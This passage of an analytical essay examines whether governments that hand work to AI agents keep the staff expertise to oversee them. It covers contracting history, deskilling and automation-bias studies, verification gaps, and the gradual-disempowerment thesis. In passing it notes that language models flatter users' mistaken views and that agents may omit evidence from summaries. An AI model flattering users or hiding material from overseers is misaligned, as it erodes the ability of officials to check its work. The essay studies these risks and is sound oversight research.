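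The record of contracting supports the claim that overseers learn by doing, at least for new and complicated products such as Starliner. The support is weaker for products that a buyer can easily test. Overseers also don't always need to have done the contractor's job. The Coast Guard had never built an aircraft, but because it still flew patrols, it noticed that a requirement for its new patrol aircraft was excessive.

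Public bodies that delegate work usually keep doing some of it themselves. English hospitals that hired consultants kept their managers, and the Air Force kept program offices even when it cut them severely. AI agents might take over a larger share of the work. A contractor needs officials to answer its questions, check its invoices and plan the next contract, but an agency could give much of that work to agents too.

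Contractors are also a less reliable store of knowledge than the argument implies. The Barrow shipyard, for example, lost much of its expertise when Britain stopped ordering submarines. Contractors' staff keep their skills only as long as the orders continue, and an agency that gave the work to AI agents instead would end those orders.

The claim that agents would leave no knowledgeable people is a prediction, since no government has yet automated that much of its work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain how it could happen. Experts learn by doing routine work when they are young, so an employer that automates this work has fewer people who can check the machines later. Senior experts also turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. The paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure either effect.

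The loss could begin before the agents are good enough to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and firms invest less in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. A law student who expects agents to decide disability appeals by 2035 has a reason to specialize in something else now. If the agents turn out unreliable, the government will be short of lawyers who can decide the appeals.

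Economists disagree about how far such a loss would go. In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, a person who works on a problem learns something useful and also adds a little to shared knowledge. An agent can give that person the answer without adding to shared knowledge. If people then make much less effort, shared knowledge can collapse, and a more accurate AI system can leave them worse off. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that nobody has measured how much less effort people would make. The objection is reasonable, because an agent that investigates a software fault could also write up the cause for other agencies, though the explanation would be of little use to an agency where nobody can tell whether it is right.

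Some of the knowledge would survive in the agents. A supplier can copy an agent or keep an old version running for years, whereas an engineer eventually retires. But a government that had to ask its agents whether their work was good would be in much the same position as the official in the Bell Report who could not understand a contractor's engineers.

A government that uses AI agents may not notice for some time that its staff are losing expertise. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that plausible AI output hides the loss of human ability, so an organization can keep up its output while losing the people who could help it recover from a failure. Rohde drew mainly on research about software companies and collected no new data, but the loss is similarly slow to show when governments use contractors.

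### What makes agents harder to oversee

Agents can produce more work than people can check. In Catalini and colleagues' model, automation gets cheaper as computing improves, but checking still takes human time, so a growing share of the output goes unchecked. Suppose 50 officials each review ten benefit decisions a day. They would review 5 percent of the decisions if a contractor's staff made 10,000 a day, but only 0.5 percent if agents made 100,000.

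A random sample of 500 decisions estimates the overall error rate about equally well in both cases, so this affects quality measurement less than it might seem to. The greater harm is to people who get a wrong decision. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the number of wrong decisions that nobody reviews rises from 190 a day to 1,990.

Many agencies may also rely on the same model. Caseworkers at different contractors will usually make different mistakes, but if 20 agencies use agents built on one model, all 20 may misread the same medical term. Changing suppliers may not help, because several companies can build their products on the same model, as they have with Claude. Government had too few suppliers long before AI, but the same company did not both build spy satellites and decide disability claims.

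An agent's reasons can be hard to follow. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that even an agent that only gathers evidence makes many small decisions about what to include. If an agent leaves a doctor's letter out of its summary of a claim, an official who sees only the summary can't tell that the letter exists. A contractor's caseworker can leave out the letter too, but her supervisor can ask her why, and other caseworkers will know the usual mistakes.

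Finally, governments may delegate judgment. Goodwin and Salem argue that a person still has to decide how to use a tank, and that even Blackwater, a private security company in Iraq, worked within fairly clear limits. Governments buy AI for general "intelligence", which makes it tempting to keep handing over decisions, one at a time. The important choices are then how officials set up the system and what they let it do. Officials can make these choices through a purchase, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires.

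But this contrast with contractors is overstated. The Deepwater joint venture chose the Coast Guard's ships, and the Air Force left contractors to manage many of its requirements under total system performance responsibility. The new element may be how easily an office can delegate such decisions. The Coast Guard held a long competition before delegating the choice of ships, whereas an office could extend an agent's powers in an afternoon by changing its instructions.

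### What makes agents easier to oversee

An auditor can run an agent again on the same case, changing only one detail. This would have been useful in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk system treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. An auditor with access to such a system could rerun 10,000 applications, changing only the applicants' nationality, and count how many results changed. This test would be harder to run on caseworkers, who would soon notice that they were seeing the same applications twice. An agent may give different answers on the same case, so the auditor would need to run each one several times, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

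An agency can also test an agent on cases with known answers. It might take 5,000 old claims that experienced officials decided and nobody successfully appealed, and see how often the agent agrees. It could repeat the test every month, which would be far too expensive with a contractor's staff. Testing also partly addresses the problem of volume. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that one evaluation can often cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

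Ready-made tests are not yet good enough for this. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks and for scores that included cost and fairness, and found no benchmark that met all their criteria. An agency could build a better test from its own files, but it would still need some people who could decide claims themselves, because somebody has to know the right answers and the old ones go out of date when the law changes.

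Officials can question an agent for as long as they like, which NASA could not do with Boeing. Caputo thinks AI could also make government easier for outsiders to question. The United States recently took three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles. Officials had to deal with 700,000 comments, and the explanation ran to 200 pages. A court or a member of Congress could use AI to find the assumptions behind such a decision and check them against the evidence.

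But getting more answers does not always help. Research from 2023 found that language models tended to agree with users' mistaken opinions. An official who asks why a claim looks fraudulent may get a convincing explanation even if the claim is honest. The official also has to know what to ask. Griffin knew to ask which designs a contractor had rejected, and why, because he had long experience with spacecraft.

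A government can also compare rival agents cheaply. Paying two companies to develop the same satellite might nearly double the cost, but running a second agent on a benefit claim could cost very little. Suppose two agents each get 2 percent of 100,000 claims wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 40 claims, and officials can find most of the other mistakes by checking the claims where the agents disagree. But if half of each agent's mistakes are shared, both will be wrong on about 1,000 claims. Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots can create false confidence.

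These advantages are greatest for the kind of work that Kelman thought a good manager could buy without knowing how to do it. An agency that handles millions of similar claims has old cases to test agents on and enough results to compare, but a space agency buying a new kind of satellite has neither. The space agency can ask three agents whether a folding mirror will jam, but if they disagree, it still needs an engineer to decide which one is right. So a benefits office might lose staff to agents and still be able to measure errors better than it could with a contractor, while a space agency that lost its engineers would have little to replace them.

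A government must also be able to run the tests. An agency gets none of these advantages if it never asks for access, or if it has no staff who can design a fair test. According to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), public bodies often lack the institutional capacity to adopt AI responsibly.

### The verification gap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that rulers can lose control without losing any formal authority. The paper distinguishes the right to decide from the practical ability to handle the information a decision depends on. A ruler who cannot check what advisers send has a verification gap, which can give the advisers more power.

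Three episodes from imperial China show how this happens. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then punished the officials who disagreed. After that, nobody dared tell the emperor the truth. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers and gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first. In the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could write his own, but he had so many documents that he usually approved theirs.

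Niu finds a modern version of each. Training can reward a model for telling users what they want to hear, search software determines which documents an official sees, and a well-written draft is much easier to approve than to replace. The comparison with the Ming secretaries is the most useful for government work. Suppose it takes an hour to decide a disability claim from the original records and a minute to approve an agent's draft. Checking the draft properly may take most of the hour the agent was meant to save, so a busy official will often sign without checking.

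This gap, too, existed with contractors. U.S. Investigative Services certified background checks that it had not finished, and the Office of Personnel Management did not find out for a long time. Testing AI agents on many cases could narrow the gap, because an agency can learn how often their drafts are wrong without redoing each one. But the tests will miss kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought to look for.

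Niu also tried to test the theory with statistics. If a government with advanced digital systems absorbs failures before the public hears of them, fewer AI failures should become public as its systems improve. Using 80 yearly observations from ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024, Niu compared a United Nations score for online public services with a database of AI incidents based on press reports and other public sources. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database contained any incident there the next year was about 10 percentage points lower.

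This is weak evidence. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Another version of the test narrowly passed the 5 percent level, but it relied on 48 observations from six countries, which is too few to trust the usual threshold. The United Nations publishes the score only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. The score had no clear link to the number of incidents per resident.

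The measures also fit the theory poorly. The score rates a government's online services, not how much AI its officials use. The database includes incidents involving private companies, such as crashes by self-driving cars, and a better government website would be unlikely to stop newspapers from reporting those.

Even a stronger result could mean either that digital governments hide failures or that they have fewer of them, and Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between the two. Niu cites the Dutch scandal and Australia's Robodebt, an automated system that sent welfare recipients debt notices and left them to prove they did not owe the money. Both countries scored well on digital government while the harm built up. These cases show that a clean record can be misleading, but they do not show how often this happens.

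### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues place the loss of expertise within a much larger theory. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. For example, a government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. They call the resulting loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

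They expect governments to adopt AI because it is cheaper, because rival countries are adopting it and because it does not refuse orders on grounds of conscience. In the milder version of their scenario, people still vote and may enjoy better public services, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. In the more extreme version, the government stops serving human interests and people can no longer force it to change.

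The theory adds a danger that the smart-buyer problem leaves out, which is the loss of people who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. A hollow state that relies on contractors still has such people. Goodwin and Salem give the example of a career civil servant whose disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine and led to impeachment proceedings. If agents had handled the paperwork, there might have been nobody to object. More technical skill would not solve this, because a government could oversee its agents competently and still use them against its own citizens.

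Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can often ignore them. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found its large oil reserves, and it remains a stable democracy. Many of the countries now adopting AI also have such institutions. The comparison is more worrying for countries where those institutions are weak.

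The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that theories of this kind include the forces that would make the problem worse but leave out those that would slow it down, such as people organizing against AI or governments restricting it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

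The history of contracting partly supports him. The Air Force abandoned total system performance responsibility and the Coast Guard took control of Deepwater from its contractors, but both acted only after expensive failures. Governments may also correct the mistakes they make in using AI agents, if the failures are visible and people still know enough to fix them. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because they expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them.

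### Does a state lose 8 percent of its ability each year?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a rate of 8 percent a year for how quickly a government that delegates to AI loses the ability to oversee it. "Policy myopia" means putting visible crises ahead of slower and less visible dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems direct attention to whatever causes the most outrage, so governments move their experts from long-term planning to emergencies. Governments then delegate more decisions to AI, which weakens the experts' abilities further.

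Let C be people's ability to question and change the AI systems' decisions, and D the share of decisions that the government delegates. Let U be 1 in a year when the ability goes unused and 0 otherwise. Then

next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U).

The model also assumes that D rises as C falls. With these numbers, the government passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years at slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 at faster ones.

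Sahoo bases the 8 percent on research about outsourcing, organizational learning and people who work with AI, but gives no page number for any of the findings. The closest match is a loss of about 8 percent a year in the privatization of Britain's prison service, a figure Sahoo attributes to John Donahue's book *The Privatization Decision*. The book came out in 1989, three years before Britain opened its first privately run prison.

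Other citations also look wrong. The paper cites an article called "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity" for the claim that organizations lose 10 to 15 percent of their ability when important roles change hands. It cites a five-page article in *The Nation*, a political magazine, for a loss of 10 to 12 percent a year in the Pentagon's technical ability. To support the separate 9 percent loss from disuse, it says that complex mental skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month and cites "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory".

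The arithmetic has problems too. Sahoo reports that people who relied on AI became 10 to 15 percent worse at correcting it each month, but then treats this as a yearly loss of about the same size. A monthly loss of 10 to 15 percent would compound to between 72 and 86 percent in a year. The citations therefore don't support the 8 percent figure, which is best treated as an assumption.

Sahoo checks the theory against the US federal budget, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. These figures cannot all be right, because $150 billion is 86 percent of only $174 billion, and the federal government spent trillions in 2007. Even if the figures were right, a fall in prevention spending would not show what happens when a government delegates decisions to AI.

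A better rate would not fix the prediction, because the equation leaves out hiring, training and learning from work, so C can never rise. Under the equation, if a government permanently delegated half its decisions and kept using its remaining ability, C would fall by 4 percent a year, leaving 13 percent after 50 years. In the earlier model of an agency's expertise, where staff learn from the work they keep, an agency that outsourced half its work would eventually settle at half its original expertise. That model also uses invented numbers, but its assumption about learning fits the cases better, since workers at the Plymouth dockyard kept their skills by repairing submarines.

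## Does relying on AI weaken the people who must check it?

Sahoo's figure of 8 percent a year lacks good evidence, but researchers have begun to measure how using AI affects individuals. Relying on AI could make people worse at checking in three ways. A benefits officer who used to spot forged pay slips may lose the ability after years of letting software check them. An officer who joined after the software arrived may never learn to spot them. And an officer who can still spot them may stop looking because the software is usually right.

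*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, a reduced ability to do a task alone, from automation complacency, poor monitoring of a trusted machine. The difference matters to a government because an officer who has stopped checking the machine's work could resume immediately, but one who never learned the task would need training first.

The best-supported finding is that people learn less when AI does a task they are supposed to be learning. The evidence is mixed on whether experts lose skills they already have. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is real but seems weaker among professionals doing their usual work than among the paid volunteers in many experiments.

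### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors used the software on some days and worked without it on others. In examinations without it, the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence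 interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, and cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was running. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it.

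The software may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed time to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centers with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if their rates in the first period were high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also saw several reasons not to blame AI alone.

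Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. That is odd, because a review of 20 randomized trials found that the software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much less careful that the software could not make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

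Someone who looked only at the second period would have concluded that the software helped, since the doctors did better with it than without it. An agency could make the same mistake if it introduced AI and then compared officials using it with officials who were not. The officials without AI might be doing worse than they did before it arrived, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

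A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

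| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the software makes doctors less attentive rather than less skilled, they may recover once they know they have to work without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the effect might be temporary in this way.

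But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group also had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the software. Extra practice could also have hidden harm in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline after their hospital introduced AI.

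*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. That is too little evidence to conclude that AI generally makes experts worse at their jobs.

### Do beginners learn less?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a set of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

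The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The researchers report this as 17 percent, although 4.15 is closer to 15 percent of 27. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions that asked people to find errors in code, which is the skill they would most need to check code written by AI. The programmers without AI probably did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them.

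Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
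| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Better programmers may prefer to ask about concepts and might have scored well on the quiz anyway. The overall difference between people with and without AI is more reliable because the researchers assigned AI access at random.

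The experiment probably exaggerates the loss in one respect. The participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn Trio properly, unlike someone who expected to use it at work for years. But the experiment may understate the loss from agents. People have to think about a problem to ask a chatbot about it, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to learn even less from an agent that needs fewer questions. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

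The group without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half said they had written code for at least seven years. A veteran official who moves to an unfamiliar government program could therefore have the same problem as a new recruit.

Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, who gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains came mainly from people who had asked for explanations. People who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains when it was taken away.

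In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people did better while they had AI but about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards without it. Most of the harm was among those who had asked AI for solutions instead of hints. In a study of 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people knew afterwards.

The results seem to depend on whether people ask AI to explain the work or to do it. People chose how to use AI in all of these studies, so the studies don't prove that the type of use caused the difference. The pattern is still a bad sign for agencies that want agents to save staff time. A new benefits officer might learn a lot by asking an agent why a claim failed and then deciding the next one herself. Approving 60 finished decisions a day would save the most time, but she would probably learn less from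 it.

### Do people stop using the skills they have?

Automation bias can lead an official to miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or to follow the software's advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favorable view of AI. This supports Niu's point that a draft is much easier to approve than to replace.

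Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them about matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Some studies did find bias among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

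One study found that future military officers were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

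The researchers thought the cadets' training, which includes work with AI, had probably helped, but acknowledged they could not prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey. The public had also taken it earlier, so the cadets may simply have had more experience with AI by the time they took it. And identifying a target in a 12-minute survey is very different from identifying one during a war.

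An official can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected that identification. A good checker must both catch errors and accept correct output, so training officials to be suspicious of everything would not help.

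The closest evidence from a civilian office is a randomized trial with caseworkers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance, mentions the trial. Chatbots helped the caseworkers answer factual questions when they were accurate, but this doesn't show how well the caseworkers would work without one.

More accurate AI may make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose an agent gets ten claims in every 100 wrong and an official catches eight of the errors, so two get through. A better agent gets only two wrong, and the official, who now checks less carefully, catches one. Only one error gets through, so claimants are better off. But if a change in the law makes the better agent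 get ten wrong, and the official still catches only half, five will get through.

### From individuals to agencies

The programmers spent about an hour on the experiment, and the trial with the Norwegian doctors lasted less than four years. An agency might rely on AI for decades. In that time most of its staff would leave, and people who had always worked with AI would replace them.

In an invented example, an agency's experienced officers catch 80 of every 100 wrong decisions, while officers who learned the job with AI catch 65. If 5 percent of the experienced officers leave each year and new officers replace them, about 36 percent of the original staff will remain after 20 years. The agency will then catch about 70 of every 100 wrong decisions, even though no individual officer has become worse. Researchers who followed the same people over time, as in the colonoscopy studies, would miss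 this loss.

The example assumes that the new officers never catch up. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after a single session, and someone who used Trio every day for a year might learn it well even with an AI assistant. Whether beginners catch up probably matters more to government than whether experts decline, because every agency eventually has to replace its experts.

People in the experiments also got much more practice than an officer would at an agency that gave whole claims to an AI agent. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without the software, and did every examination themselves even when it was on.

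An agency can also lose expertise by needing fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army unit using the Maven system needed 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Even if all 20 are excellent, far fewer people practice the work. Experiments on individuals cannot measure this loss because they study only the people who remain.

An agency may also do better than its average employee by sending difficult cases to its best people or having two officers check the same decision. Yao argues that keeping a few specialists is not enough, because caseworkers must still be able to explain a decision to the person it affects. Yao also expects the loss to build up, since each task that people successfully hand over removes another chance to practice judging such work. This is plausible, but Yao argues it philosophically and does not test it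 with data.

### What is missing

The most useful missing measurement is an agency's error-detection rate, the share of known errors that its staff catch. An agency could measure it by giving officers a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions to check before it delegates the work, and every year afterwards. It would also have to count how many correct decisions they reject, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It could compare its results with those of a similar agency that still did the work itself. Researchers do not seem to have published such a before-and-after measurement for any government agency.

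Some agencies already publish figures that look similar. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study, cites the official payment error rates for SNAP, the US food assistance program. Those rates would help show whether people received the right amount after a state started using AI, but not whether its staff had become better or worse at checking.

Suppose an agent gets 4 percent of payments wrong and officers catch half of the errors, leaving 2 percent wrong. A few years later, a better agent gets 2 percent wrong, but officers catch just a quarter of the errors, leaving 1.5 percent wrong. The published error rate has improved, although the officers are half as good at catching errors.

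Asking staff how AI affects them is not a reliable substitute for measuring it. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge their effects. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, however, the programmers without AI correctly thought they had learned more.

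It would also help to know how long staff would need to do the work properly again if the AI became unavailable. Agencies could find out by having some offices work without it for a month and measuring their speed and errors each week. A quick recovery would suggest that staff had only stopped paying attention, as some of the Polish doctors may have done. If staff were still struggling at the end of the month, they had probably lost the skill or never learned it. Records from before the agency delegated the work would help distinguish between those two explanations.

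## What could keep a state able to oversee its AI agents?

Agencies do not measure whether their staff can still check an AI agent, and they could need years to rebuild that ability, so a government that waits for proof of its loss may act too late. Several older safeguards could help sooner. Laws can require agencies to stay competent, outside experts can advise them, contracts can give them the right to test what they buy, and agencies can have people handle some cases. AI might also do some of the checking. But most of these safeguards work only if the government still employs some people who know the work.

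### A legal duty to stay competent

Companies that run nuclear sites in Britain already have such a duty. Their licenses require them to keep enough money and staff to operate safely, and to control any reorganization that might affect safety. Breaking a license condition is a criminal offense, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, an older text from the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated the sites at the time.

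The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does that job. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) is a guide for inspectors judging whether a company relies too heavily on contractors. The guide is only advice, but the license conditions behind it are legally binding. ONR expects each company to keep a "core safety capability", meaning the knowledge, experience and resources it needs to stay in control of safety at all times. This includes people who can act as an intelligent customer, which means they can recognize when work is needed, specify and supervise it, and decide whether to accept it.

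When a contractor prepares a plant's safety case (the argument and evidence that the plant is safe), the company's own staff must know whether the contractor used the right data and assumptions. They must also be able to challenge the work and lead the presentation of the argument to ONR, but they don't need to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves. This is a higher standard than Kelman set for a buyer and probably a lower one than Griffin set.

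ONR considers direct employment the most secure source of this knowledge. It also accepts staff on loan from a parent company, and contractors who work under the company's own rules and training, if the company can show that it will always have enough of them. It never accepts the outside firm that designed the plant as a source, even if that firm stays for decades.

The company must also look for weak points, such as equipment that only one contractor understands. If it wants to outsource a major part of its technical work, it has to assess the effect on its own expertise and share the assessment with ONR. This lets an inspector consider all the contracts together, which addresses the Bell Report's warning that contracts can each be justified but do harm in combination.

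A similar duty for AI agents might require a benefits agency to list the posts that need someone who can decide a claim unaided, and to justify any plan to give agents more of the work. Neither the agent nor its supplier's engineers would count toward the minimum. An inspector could pick a claim and ask an official to explain the decision without the agent's help.

To justify the rule, ONR cites several disasters and near misses that it blames partly on decisions about contractors, including the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. These cases show why a company might need such expertise, but not whether the rule has prevented accidents.

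The duty would also be harder to enforce against a government. ONR can take action against a company, but a budget office that wants cheaper services may be reluctant to punish an agency for cutting staff. The United States once had a weaker version of this duty in a 1979 circular that protected a core of in-house research ability. The office that wrote the circular dropped the protection four years later, which would have been harder to do if the duty had been in a statute.

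Agencies can also avoid a duty by arguing that it doesn't apply. The American safeguards for high-impact AI apply only when an AI tool's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably don't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency might reasonably argue that a tool is not the main basis for a decision if an official reviews its output. But if the official approves almost everything, the tool has made most of the decisions and the agency has avoided some of the testing that the safeguards require.

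Caputo would have each agency keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of every AI system it used in an official action. A large enough change to a model would require the agency to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its systems properly, which would give its lawyers a reason to want good audits. But judges would have to tell good audits from bad ones, and an agency could hire a contractor to produce an audit that nobody in the agency understood.

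### Experts on retainer

An agency that cannot hire enough specialists can share them. Air Force space programs have long shared the engineers of the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing code, such centers can see government and company data that an ordinary contractor could not. They must also avoid conflicts of interest and may not use their position to compete with private firms, so a satellite maker can show Aerospace's engineers its test results without helping a rival.

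A center for AI agents could work the same way. It could test several companies' models, keep the results from one year to the next, and help a small agency that needs an AI specialist for only three weeks a year. Its staff could spend their careers on government problems, unlike a consultant who moves to another client when the project ends.

The government has to fund such a center even in years when nothing goes wrong, which makes its budget tempting to cut, as happened with the Air Force's centers in the 1990s. The government also has to listen to the center's engineers. Aerospace was in place throughout the troubled SBIRS High and Future Imagery Architecture programs, but its engineers could not reject an unrealistic bid or refuse a general's new requirement.

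A cheaper option is a team of technologists inside government who move between agencies. In 2023 Sitaraman and Eyre proposed a US AI Service modeled on the US Digital Service, which had 215 employees in January 2022. The Digital Service could hire people from technology companies quickly because it was exempt from the normal competitive hiring process. But these appointments lasted two years, or four at most with an extension, so the government kept losing the people it had trained.

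The president could create the new service by executive order, but a later president could close it just as easily. In early 2025 the government fired about 40 employees of the Digital Service, more than 20 others resigned, and 18F was closed around the same time. Sitaraman and Eyre also wanted Congress to create a permanent technology agency, which would take longer to set up but be harder to abolish.

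### Public evaluators of AI

Governments have also set up offices to test the most advanced AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The US Commerce Department has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The $10 million is about a third of 1 percent of what civilian agencies committed to AI in a recent budget cycle. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including computing, the center could afford 25.

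CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the center's parent institute was still filling in as director when AP looked into the center in November. By then the center had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had asked why.

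The center's access to models has depended largely on companies' cooperation. Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the center. AP contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars themselves, publish the results and set national standards. A company that cooperates voluntarily can refuse a test it expects to fail, or stop cooperating if a report embarrasses it.

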